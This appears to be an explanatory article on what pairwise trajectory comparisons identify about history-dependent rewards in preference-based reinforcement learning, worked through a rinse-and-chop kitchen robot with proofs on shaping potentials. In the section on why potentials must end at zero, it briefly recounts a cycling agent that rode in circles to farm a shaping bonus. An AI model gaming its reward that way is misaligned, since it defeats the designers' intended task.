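# What trajectory comparisons can and cannot reveal about a history-dependent reward

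## Histories, returns and the model of noisy choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and traditionally an engineer writes the function that produces it. Writing this function is hard because it has to favour the task without leaving room for unwanted shortcuts. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that the learned behaviour is sensitive to mistakes in the function.

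Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written reward function with one learned from human judgements. A person sees two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. After many picks, an algorithm fits a reward function that explains them, and the agent trains on that function. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) gave the method its familiar form. People watched pairs of short movie clips and said which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Pairs of this last kind were left out of the data. Robotics researchers and language model developers have since adopted the method.

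The person judges a run of behaviour as a whole, but the reward function assigns a number to each step. How well the judgments determine those numbers depends on how freely the numbers can vary, and they can vary most freely when the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it.

### States, actions and histories

An episode is one run of the agent from start to finish. At each step the agent is in some state (for a robot, where its arm is and what is on the table), takes an action and arrives in a next state, which may depend partly on chance. The number of steps is the horizon, H. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, the environment has the Markov property. Such an environment and a reward function that has the same property form a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field.

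The history at step t is everything that has happened in the episode so far, in order:

hₜ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ)

where s stands for states and a for actions. A trajectory is a complete history, from the start of the episode to its end.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy sets the probability of each action from the current state alone, whereas a history-dependent policy may also take into account how the agent reached that state. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some Markov policy is always optimal, so allowing history-dependent policies does not raise the best achievable return. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) nevertheless allow history-dependent policies, because they study preferences over whole trajectories, and these preferences need not come from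 a Markov reward.

Histories form a tree rooted at the starting state. Each branch adds an action and a state it can lead to, making the history one step longer. The leaves are the trajectories. Different histories can reach the same state at the same step but remain distinct, so branches never rejoin and each history has exactly one path back to the root. With S states, A actions and H steps, there can be as many as (SA)ᴴ trajectories, if each is counted only up to its last action. For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is about 10³².

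### Rewards on the branches

Now put a number on each branch of the tree. The number on the branch from hₜ to hₜ₊₁ is the per-step reward, r(hₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and the return of a trajectory is the sum of the numbers along its path from root to leaf:

G(τ) = r(h₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(h₁, a₁, s₂) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r(hₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁, sₕ), where the subscript ₕ in the last term stands for the horizon H.

The discount γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives three steps into the episode is multiplied by 0.729, and at γ = 1 timing makes no difference. The 2017 paper on movie clips used no discount, which, according to a footnote, models a person who does not mind when things happen within a clip. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) defines the discounted sum in the general form given here, where the reward is a function of the whole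 sequence of states up to the current step.

A Markov reward is a special case that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so it assigns the same number to every branch where the same transition occurs, whatever the history. For the environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, a reward with one entry per state, action and step has only 800 entries. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward can assign a different number to each branch of the tree.

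In *Rewarding Behaviors*, a 1996 paper on planning, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argued that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards. Human judgement gives another reason to drop the assumption. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) observe in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* that a person watches a trajectory from beginning to end, and what they have already seen can affect how they judge the next step. The cause may be psychological, such as mood or memory, or the person may have sensibly taken account of a relevant fact that the state description leaves out. In one of the paper's test tasks, the agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has first picked up a key in another zone. The state contains only the agent's position, so it does not determine whether being in the treasure zone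 earns a reward.

Adding the missing fact to the state, in this case whether the agent held the key, would make the reward Markov again. If the state is the entire history, every history-dependent reward becomes a Markov reward on the tree. But Early and colleagues note that designers usually do not know in advance which facts about the past matter, so a learning system has to work them out from the data.

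Most current work still uses the simpler form. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), for example, fits a function of the current state and action to comparisons of trajectory segments. There are exceptions in robotics, such as *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which gives its reward model the history of observations, whereas standard models score single observations or short segments.

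### A robot that rinses and chops

A very small example is enough to show what a history-dependent reward can do. A kitchen robot has some vegetables to prepare. It first rinses them (R) or does not (N), and then it chops them (C) or waits (W). Either way it stands at the chopping board before the second action, and its state does not record whether the vegetables are clean. There are four trajectories, with these returns:

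```
start
 ├── R (rinse)
 │    ├── C (chop)    RC    return  1
 │    └── W (wait)    RW    return  0
 └── N (no rinse)
      ├── C (chop)    NC    return −2
      └── W (wait)    NW    return  0
```

Chopping clean vegetables gives a return of 1 and waiting gives 0. Chopping dirty vegetables gives −2, say because the robot has to throw them out and scrub the board. There is no discount (γ = 1). One way to assign the rewards is to put 0 on both first steps and the whole return on the second step, though other assignments give the same totals.

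Could a simpler reward do the job, with one number for each action at each step? Write x(R) and x(N) for the numbers at the first step and y(C) and y(W) for those at the second. The two trajectories that begin with a rinse require

x(R) + y(C) = 1 and x(R) + y(W) = 0, so y(C) − y(W) = 1.

The two that begin without one require

x(N) + y(C) = −2 and x(N) + y(W) = 0, so y(C) − y(W) = −2.

No pair of numbers satisfies both. Chopping adds 1 after a rinse and subtracts 2 otherwise, but a reward that cannot depend on the rinse must give chopping a single value. A discount would not help, since it multiplies y(C) and y(W) by the same factor.

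The contradiction does not depend on the exact sizes of the returns. Anyone who prefers RC to RW and NW to NC needs y(C) to be both larger and smaller than y(W). Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove in general that some orderings of trajectories fit no Markov reward. They find the same obstacle when the task is a set of acceptable policies. Their simplest example of this is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward on grid positions makes the four policies that do so strictly better than all others.

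The example also shows why a policy may need to depend on history. If the robot controls both actions, it needs no memory to rinse and then chop. But suppose the tap is dry half the time, forcing the robot to skip the rinse. A robot that remembers what it did can chop after a rinse and wait otherwise, which earns ½ on average. A robot without memory must treat both cases alike. Always chopping earns −½ on average, always waiting earns 0, and no random mixture does better than 0.

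A learner that forgets the past can get stuck even when the tap works. Pendrith and McGarity's *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* studies a problem with the same structure, with two steps, two actions at each and total rewards of 1, −2, 0 and 2. A learner that changes its choice at only one step at a time can get stuck on the total of 1, because changing either choice alone lowers the total. The kitchen robot can get stuck on NW in much the same way, because rinsing without chopping gains nothing and chopping without rinsing loses 2.

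### How a person chooses between two trajectories

People do not always pick the trajectory with the higher return. They misjudge, or lose attention, and two good runs can be hard to tell apart. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Drago, Mussi and colleagues describe as the most common choice in preference-based reinforcement learning. For two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ it sets

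P(τ₁ over τ₂) = exp(β G(τ₁)) / [exp(β G(τ₁)) + exp(β G(τ₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)])).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of β times the difference of the returns. If two trajectories have equal returns, each is chosen with probability one half. The probability of choosing the better one rises towards 1 as the gap widens, so mistakes are most likely between trajectories with similar returns. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula and calls it Boltzmann noise. Much of what follows starts from that paper's analysis.

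The inverse temperature β (beta) measures how reliable the labeller is. At β = 0, the labeller picks either trajectory with equal probability. RC's return is 1 higher than RW's, so the labeller picks RC in 52.5% of cases at β = 0.1, in 73.1% at β = 1, and almost always at β = 10. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) explains that in the limit of infinite β, a choice becomes a strict constraint that the chosen trajectory's return is at least as high as the other's. The kitchen example keeps β = 1, which also fixes the unit of the return.

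| Choice | Difference of returns | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC over RW | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.731 |
| RW over NC | 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.881 |
| RC over NC | 3 | 20.09 to 1 | 0.953 |

The odds in the first two rows multiply to give the odds in the third, as they always do under this model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that the model can be derived from this multiplication rule, which it traces to a 1955 paper, and collects many other derivations along with some history. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related to it.

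Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human data are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly. The exact shape of the curve may be the lesser problem, at least for fitting data, because Hamilton and colleagues report that the main rival, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, usually gives very similar fits using a normal distribution instead of the logistic one. A more serious problem is that the formula cannot represent the answer of a person who finds two trajectories incomparable because one is faster and the other safer.

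### Unlimited data and what they could settle

If 100 people compare RC with RW and the true probability is 0.731, the observed share will typically miss it by four or five percentage points. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical error falls below half a point. "Infinite data" means the limit in which each pair has been compared so often that its choice probability is known exactly. No real data set reaches this limit, but the idealisation is useful because it separates ignorance that more labelling would remove from ignorance that no amount of the same sort of labelling could remove.

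In economics, a quantity is identified if the model and everything that unlimited data would reveal together determine it uniquely (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). If we learn only that two numbers add up to 1, their sum is identified but neither number is. Lewbel stresses that identification comes before estimation, because no statistical method can recover an unidentified quantity, however large the sample. Identification also depends on the model, which for trajectory comparisons includes the logistic curve, the value of β, and whether the candidate rewards are only Markov ones or every labelling of the tree.

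Suppose we knew the exact choice probability for every pair of the robot's four trajectories, and allowed the reward to depend on history in any way. What would those probabilities determine about the reward, and what would they leave undetermined, such as whether the credit for RC belongs to the rinsing or the chopping? Which of the undetermined parts could affect what the robot does?

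## What comparisons of whole trajectories determine

For the kitchen robot, exact choice probabilities determine all four returns up to a shared constant. They do not determine whether the reward for RC came from the rinse or the chop. Neither the unknown constant nor the unknown source of the reward affects which policy is best, at least under ideal conditions, where labellers see each trajectory in full, follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known β, and compare every pair of trajectories an unlimited number of times.

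### From probabilities to returns

Write p for the probability that a labeller picks τ₁ over τ₂. Under the model, the odds p / (1 − p) equal exp(β [G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)]). Taking the natural logarithm gives

log [p / (1 − p)] = β [G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)].

The left side is the log-odds of the choice, and dividing it by β gives the difference between the two returns. This works because the logistic curve rises everywhere, so two different gaps in return never produce the same probability. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the same reason in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for their statement that choice probabilities determine the return function up to an additive constant.

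To turn differences into returns, Skalse and colleagues compare every trajectory with one reference trajectory, which can be any of them. Take RW as the reference for the robot, with β = 1:

| Choice | Probability | Log-odds | Recovered return |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC over RW | 0.731 | 1 | G(RW) + 1 |
| NC over RW | 0.119 | −2 | G(RW) − 2 |
| NW over RW | 0.500 | 0 | G(RW) |

Setting G(RW) to 0 gives the original returns: 1 for RC, −2 for NC and 0 for the other two. Setting it to 10 gives 11, 8 and 10, which fit just as well because the model uses only differences between returns. The constant therefore has to be chosen by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero, which here would give 1.25 for RC, −1.75 for NC and 0.25 for RW and NW.

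The robot's four trajectories form six pairs, but the three probabilities from comparisons with the reference determine the other three, such as the 0.953 for RC over NC. In general, n − 1 comparisons with the reference are enough for n trajectories.

We can infer the size of the difference in returns only from how often labellers make mistakes. If everyone always picked RC over RW, we would learn that RC is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data. When a probability is near 0 or 1, even a small error in it can greatly change the inferred difference in returns. With β = 1, moving from 50% to 51% changes the inferred difference by 0.04, while moving from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70.

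### Log-odds around a loop

Real choice probabilities need not come from any return function. To check whether they could, take three trajectories A, B and C and add up the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. If a return function G lies behind the choices, the sum is

β [G(A) − G(B)] + β [G(B) − G(C)] + β [G(C) − G(A)] = 0,

since each return appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same cancellation happens on a loop of any length. This is the cycle condition, and it is the multiplication rule for odds in logarithmic form. For the loop through RC, RW and NC, the log-odds are 1, 2 and −3.

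Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, some return function fits them. When labellers compare every pair, checking the triangles that include the reference trajectory is enough. If G(τ) is defined as the log-odds of τ over the reference, divided by β, then a zero sum around the triangle formed by τ₁, τ₂ and the reference makes the log-odds of τ₁ over τ₂ equal β [G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)], as the model requires. If some pairs are missing, longer loops need checking too.

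Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, draw a parallel with trade. In a market where every good exchanges for every other at some rate, a single list of prices can account for all the rates only if trading one good for a second, and the second for a third, yields as much as trading the first for the third directly. Otherwise a trader could profit from a cycle of trades that ends with the original good. Returns correspond to the logarithms of prices.

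*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a simple case that fails the test. People prefer the first of three options to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. Each preference has log-odds of log 2, so the log-odds around the loop sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, and no reward can reproduce all three probabilities.

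Such a loop can arise even if no individual is inconsistent. Suppose three labellers who hardly ever make mistakes rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, so pooling their answers produces the loop. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair would give all three options the same return and predict 50% for every pair.

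A history-dependent reward cannot fix this, because the contradiction is in the returns themselves. When the cycle condition holds, a history-dependent reward can always produce the required returns. For example, for any γ > 0, the reward can be G(τ) / γᴴ⁻¹ on the last step and 0 on every other step. The cycle condition is therefore the only restriction that the model places on choice probabilities between 0 and 1. Markov rewards are more restricted. The robot's returns satisfy the cycle condition, but no reward that is independent of the rinse can produce them.

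The condition can also fail when the preferences form a clear order. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. People prefer A to both B and C, and B to C. But the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 5ε instead of 0, so no return function fits them perfectly. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives approximately 8ε/3 to A, 10ε/3 to B and 0 to C. B gets the highest score even though people prefer A to B, because B's wide margin over C raises its score.

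The conflict disappears if each pair can have its own β. Returns of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C then reproduce the probabilities, with β equal to ε for A and B, ε/2 for A and C, and 5ε for B and C. Using one β for all pairs is therefore a substantial assumption about people, and comparisons of chatbots provide evidence against it. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests the multiplication rule on data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. The rule fails for similar models, because people choose between them more decisively than their comparisons with other models would predict.

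Trajectories with a common beginning may or may not show the same effect. If they did, labellers might compare RC with RW, which both start with a rinse, more reliably than they compare either with NC. For example, multiplying the log-odds for that pair by 1.37 would raise the probability of choosing RC from 73% to 80%, and the log-odds around the loop through RC, RW and NC would sum to 0.37. An analyst who assumed a single β would then recover different returns depending on which pairs she used.

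### Rewards that fit the same data

Many different per-step rewards can produce the same returns. Skalse and colleagues offer a general way to decide whether this ambiguity matters. They treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward to whatever unlimited data of that kind would reveal. Two rewards belong to the same class if f gives the same result for both, so the data cannot show which is the true one.

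The intended use of the reward is a second function, g, which might produce the best policy or the ranking of all policies. The data source suffices for that use if, for any two rewards r₁ and r₂,

f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

In other words, it must not matter which member of the class the method happens to learn. Here are three candidate rewards for the robot:

| Step | Late credit | Early credit | Doubled |
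|---|---|---|---|
| Rinse | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chop after rinsing | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait after rinsing | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Skip the rinse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chop without rinsing | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Wait without rinsing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trajectory has the same return under the late-credit reward as under the early-credit reward, so comparisons of whole trajectories put the two in one class. The doubled reward belongs to another class because, with β = 1, labellers would choose RC over RW 88% of the time under it instead of 73%. All three rewards have the same best policy, but rinsing earns credit under only one of the first two. Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source, so further processing of the comparisons cannot determine whether rinsing earns credit.

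Drago and colleagues also first work out which models produce the same distribution of answers, and then ask what all of those models guarantee about the resulting policies. Their work also shows that only rewards with a single scale of value leave just one constant free. When labellers have several objectives and can answer that two trajectories are incomparable, their answers don't determine the individual objectives. With two objectives, the answers don't determine which is which, and with three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives can fit the same answers. The sum of the objectives is still identified under the paper's assumptions.

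Skalse and colleagues work out the classes for Markov rewards, where members can differ by potential shaping, which moves reward between steps. The definition of a class does not depend on the Markov property, so it also applies to rewards on histories. Each class is then larger, because many more rewards give the same returns.

### Why the constant leaves the ranking of policies alone

A policy π and the environment together give each trajectory a probability:

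P(τ | π) = P(s₀) · π(a₀ | h₀) · P(s₁ | h₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · P(s₂ | h₁, a₁) · …

The policy's expected return, written J(π), is the average of G weighted by these probabilities:

J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) G(τ), summed over all trajectories.

Now suppose that the comparisons have led us to a return function G′ that differs from the true one by a constant, so that G′(τ) = G(τ) + c for every trajectory. The expected return of π under G′ is

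J′(π) = Σ P(τ | π) [G(τ) + c] = J(π) + c Σ P(τ | π) = J(π) + c,

because the probabilities sum to 1. Every policy gains the same c. For any two policies, J′(π₁) − J′(π₂) = J(π₁) − J(π₂), so the ranking stays the same, as do the gaps between policies. This completes the proof.

In the kitchen where the tap is dry half the time, adding 10 to each return raises the average for remembering the rinse from 0.5 to 10.5, for always waiting from 0 to 10, and for always chopping from −0.5 to 9.5. The ranking of the three policies stays the same.

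The proof allows the policy π(aₜ | hₜ) to depend on the entire history. The environment's probabilities enter only as weights, so the argument still holds if they change. For example, comparisons collected while the tap worked perfectly would still rank policies correctly for a kitchen where the tap often fails, as long as the labellers had also compared the trajectories without a rinse.

Lang and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that the comparisons determine the optimal policy. The full ranking of policies is useful because training often stops short of the optimum. Partly for this reason, *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares types of objective by the policy rankings they can express. One type, like G here, assigns an arbitrary number to each trajectory and ranks policies by their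 average. The paper considers only policies that depend on the current state alone, but the proof above does not need this restriction. The paper also warns that such general objectives are usually intractable to optimise, so knowing G determines which policy is best but usually doesn't provide a practical way to find it.

The proof ranks policies by expected return, not by how often they win comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the two goals can favour different policies. For example, if a robot without memory has a tap that works 65% of the time and it always chops, it earns 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × (−2) = −0.05 on average, slightly less than the 0 it would earn by waiting. Yet labellers would prefer a chopping run to a waiting run with probability 0.65 × 0.731 + 0.35 × 0.119 = 0.517. This happens because the logistic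 curve flattens at its ends, so an occasional large loss lowers the win probability less than it lowers the average return. Converting each pair's probability to log-odds before averaging removes the discrepancy.

### Assumptions behind the result

The argument from choice probabilities to a ranking of policies needs all of the following:

- Labellers compare every pair of trajectories, or at least enough pairs to link each one to the reference, and we know the resulting probabilities without error.
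- They see everything that happens in a trajectory. Lang and colleagues show that the guarantee can break down when labellers have to guess at part of it.
- A single return function lies behind all the choices, and the noise follows the logistic curve. Pooling people who disagree can violate this, as the loop of 2/3 probabilities shows.
- β is the same for every pair, and we know its value. An unknown β would leave the scale of the returns open as well as the constant.
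- The agent cares only about expected return over complete episodes. For an agent that wanted, say, the best chance of a return above zero, the constant would matter.
- Training succeeds in ranking policies by that expected return, however the learned reward divides it among the steps. The late-credit and early-credit rewards agree on every total, but a robot that looked only one step ahead would see a reason to rinse under the second and none under the first.

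## The reward changes that comparisons cannot see

The kitchen robot's late-credit and early-credit rewards belong to a large class of rewards that comparisons cannot distinguish. A single formula describes the whole class, for any number of steps and any dependence on history. It comes from reward shaping, an older technique for speeding up learning.

### Paying early and deducting later

Start from the late-credit reward. Pay the robot an extra u for rinsing and deduct u from the next step, whether it chops or waits. The two trajectories that begin with a rinse gain u and then lose it, so their returns stay the same. Do the same with another amount, v, for skipping the rinse. Finally, deduct an amount k from the first step whatever the robot does, which lowers all four returns equally. With no discount, the rewards are now:

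| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rinse | u − k |
| Chop after rinsing | 1 − u |
| Wait after rinsing | −u |
| Skip the rinse | v − k |
| Chop without rinsing | −2 − v |
| Wait without rinsing | −v |

Setting u = 1 and the other two to zero gives the early-credit reward. Setting u = 100 instead gives the robot 100 for rinsing, then −99 for chopping or −100 for waiting. With v = −2 and the others at zero, the robot gets −2 for skipping the rinse and 2 for standing idle next to dirty vegetables. Under each of these rewards, labellers choose RC over RW 73.1% of the time.

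A history potential keeps the accounts for such changes. It is a number Φ(h) attached to each history h, and it changes the reward for the step from hₜ to hₜ₊₁ as follows:

r′(hₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = r(hₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + γ Φ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ).

In the kitchen, Φ is k at the start, u after a rinse, v after skipping it, and 0 on the four complete trajectories. The potential is the reward the robot has received in advance, so after a rinse, u still has to be deducted. With discounting, the deduction must be larger than the advance because later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, an extra 0.9 for the rinse requires a deduction of 1 at the next step.

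### The theorem and its proof

Take two rewards r and r′ that may depend on history, in an episode of H steps with γ > 0. Labellers compare all pairs of trajectories and follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same known β > 0. The two rewards then give the same comparison probabilities exactly when there is a history potential Φ such that

- r′ equals r + γ Φ(next history) − Φ(current history) at every step,
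- Φ is 0 on every complete trajectory, and
- Φ has the same value k at every possible start.

Suppose first that such a potential exists. The difference between the two returns of a trajectory τ is

G′(τ) − G(τ) = [γ Φ(h₁) − Φ(h₀)] + γ [γ Φ(h₂) − Φ(h₁)] + γ² [γ Φ(h₃) − Φ(h₂)] + …

The term γ Φ(h₁) in the first bracket cancels −γ Φ(h₁) from the second, γ² Φ(h₂) cancels in the same way, and so on to the end. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two outer terms remain:

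G′(τ) − G(τ) = γᴴ Φ(τ) − Φ(h₀) = 0 − k.

Every return falls by the same k, which leaves every comparison probability unchanged.

For the other direction, suppose the probabilities agree. The returns then differ by a constant, as the reconstruction from log-odds showed. Call it k, so that G′(τ) = G(τ) − k for every trajectory. Write dᵢ for the amount by which r′ exceeds r at step i of a given history, and define

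Φ(hₜ) = γ⁻ᵗ (k + d₀ + γ d₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹ dₜ₋₁).

Each history has only one path back to the root, so the differences in the bracket are unambiguous. This potential has all the required properties:

- At the start there are no differences to add, so Φ(h₀) = k.
- One step later the bracket has one more term, γᵗ dₜ. Therefore γ Φ(hₜ₊₁) = Φ(hₜ) + dₜ, so the potential produces exactly the change dₜ in the reward.
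- At the end the bracket contains k + G′(τ) − G(τ), which is 0.

This completes the proof. Only one potential with these properties links r to r′, because the returns determine k and each value of Φ determines the next.

The condition on the starting states matters only when episodes can begin in different states. If Φ were 1 at one starting state and 0 at another, only the returns from the first would fall, and labellers' choices between trajectories from the two would change. The agent would have no reason to behave differently, because it does not choose where it starts.

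For Markov rewards, this result is Theorem 3.9 of Skalse and colleagues, and their Lemma B.3 contains the main part of the proof. The theorem concerns environments that never end, with γ strictly between 0 and 1, and its potential is a function of the state. Skalse and colleagues leave non-Markov rewards to future work, but their theorem extends to them if we treat each history as a state. An action then leads from a history to one of its one-step extensions, and complete trajectories become terminal states that repeat forever with zero reward. Any history-dependent reward is Markov on these states, and there are finitely many of them, so the theorem applies. The direct proof above also covers γ = 1.

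The original theorem also allows any change to the rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach. A tree that contains only possible histories has no such transitions.

Theorem 3.7 in the same paper covers the case where people score each trajectory with its exact return instead of comparing pairs. These scores would require k to be zero but add no other constraint, so they still would not determine how much of RC's return comes from the rinse.

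### What the Markov property rules out

When the reward is Markov, the potential can depend only on the state, which is a real restriction because the agent may reach one state by many routes. Lemma B.3 has to show that the route makes no difference. Skalse and colleagues take any path of n steps from a start to a state s, with returns G(path) and G′(path) under the two rewards. They then continue from s to the end of the trajectory and work out how far the two returns of the continuation differ:

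G(continuation) − G′(continuation) = γ⁻ⁿ (k − G(path) + G′(path)).

The left side does not depend on the path to s, and the right side does not depend on the continuation. Both must therefore depend on s alone, and their common value is the potential at s. The right side is the expression that defines Φ(hₜ) above, with the path in place of the history. On the tree, only one path reaches each history, so the value no longer has to be the same across different paths.

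Changing the returns in the kitchen example shows how much this agreement can settle. Suppose they are 3 for RC, 2 for RW, 1 for NC and 0 for NW. These returns fit a reward with one number for each action at each step. Every such reward that fits them gives 2 more for rinsing than for skipping, and 1 more for chopping than for waiting. Shaping cannot alter either gap, because the robot is in the same state at the chopping board whether or not it has rinsed. A potential on states has a single value there, so shaping adds the same amount for rinsing as for not rinsing.

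If the reward may depend on history, the potential can have one value after a rinse and another after skipping it. The same four returns also fit a reward that is zero at the first step and the full amount at the second. So when an analyst fits a Markov reward and concludes that rinsing receives a credit of 2, her conclusion depends on her choice of model as well as on the labellers' answers.

The comparisons do show that rinsing is the better first step in the original kitchen. If the robot acts as well as possible afterwards, rinsing leads to a total of 1 − k and skipping leads to −k, a gap of 1 for any u, v and k. Lemma B.1 of Skalse and colleagues shows that shaping a Markov reward lowers the expected future return from each state by Φ(s) and leaves the gaps between actions in that state unchanged. On the tree, the same holds for each history.

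### Counting the free numbers

Suppose the agent has two actions at every step, each with a fixed outcome. The tree then has 2 branches at the first step, 4 at the second and 2ᴴ at the last, for a total of 2ᴴ⁺¹ − 2 step rewards. The comparisons determine the returns of the 2ᴴ trajectories up to a constant, which gives 2ᴴ − 1 independent numbers. The reward can change along the other 2ᴴ − 1 dimensions without affecting any comparison.

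| Steps (H) | Step rewards | Identified dimensions | Invisible dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |

Counting potentials gives the same result. Φ must be zero on complete trajectories but can take any value on each unfinished history, including the start, where its value is k. The kitchen robot has three unfinished histories (the start, R and N), which correspond to k, u and v. In any tree with a single start, the number of invisible dimensions equals the number of unfinished histories.

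The identified dimensions are combinations of step rewards. No single step reward is identified, because a suitable potential can give it any value. The difference between two actions' rewards after the same history is identified only at the last step. After a rinse, for example, the reward for chopping is (1 − u) − (−u) = 1 higher than the reward for waiting, whatever u is. At earlier steps, the potential can raise the reward for one action and not the other, as long as later rewards offset the increase.

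Half of the dimensions are invisible because each history has two extensions. With b extensions, the invisible share is 1/b. In the environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, each history can have 40 extensions, so only 2.5% of the dimensions are invisible, but that is still about 3 × 10³⁰ free numbers. A potential that depended only on the state and the step number would have at most 191 free numbers, one for each of the 10 states after each of the first 19 steps and one for the start.

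These counts assume that the reward for a step may depend on where the step leads. When outcomes are deterministic, this assumption makes no difference, since the history and the action already determine the next history. When outcomes are random, a reward that depends only on the history and the action leaves less freedom, because any advance must be the same for every outcome of an action. Skalse and colleagues describe the corresponding restriction for Markov rewards.

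### Why the potential must end at zero

The condition at the end is easy to overlook, and early work on shaping did not need it. Reward shaping adds a bonus to the reward to help an agent learn faster, but a badly chosen bonus can change what the agent learns to do. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) recounts how a cycling agent that received a bonus for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles near it, collecting the bonus repeatedly without arriving.

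In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a bonus of the form γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Under such a bonus, the cyclist gains nothing by circling, because it loses on the way back from the goal whatever it earned on the way there, allowing for the discount. They also proved that no other form of bonus is safe for all transition probabilities. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that readers sometimes overstate this second result, since other bonuses can be harmless in a particular environment.

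The 1999 result covers tasks that run forever and tasks that end in a single absorbing state. In a task that runs forever, the leftover term γⁿ Φ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In an episode that stops after H steps, the term γᴴ Φ(final history) remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing how the episode ends.

Suppose an engineer sets Φ to 3 once the vegetables are in pieces and 0 before that, with no discount. The return of RC rises from 1 to 4 and that of NC from −2 to 1, while the two waiting trajectories stay at 0. Labellers who followed the new reward would choose RW over NC 26.9% of the time instead of 88.1%, so the comparisons would reveal the change. The best policy would also be different. If the tap is dry half the time, always chopping now earns 2.5 on average, and chopping only after a rinse earns 2.

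According to Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Marek Grześ solved this problem in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the last step, whenever that step comes and whatever state the agent is in. In the kitchen, this cancels the engineer's bonus entirely, because the robot received it only at the end.

When all episodes have the same length, Φ doesn't have to be zero on complete trajectories, as long as it equals the same constant c on all of them. We can then subtract γᴴ⁻ᵗ c from the potential at each step t, which gives a potential that ends at zero and produces the same rewards. But when episodes can differ in length and γ is below 1, the constant adds a different amount, γⁿc, to the return of an episode that ends after n steps. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, it adds 0.59 after 5 steps and 0.35 after 10, so the agent gains by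 finishing early.

### Potentials that depend on the past

After 1999, researchers let potentials depend on more than the state. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change with time. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, use a potential that depends on the list of states visited so far. People name a few subgoals, and the potential rises by a fixed amount each time the agent reaches the next one. This potential needs the history because the agent may pass through the same state before and after reaching a subgoal.

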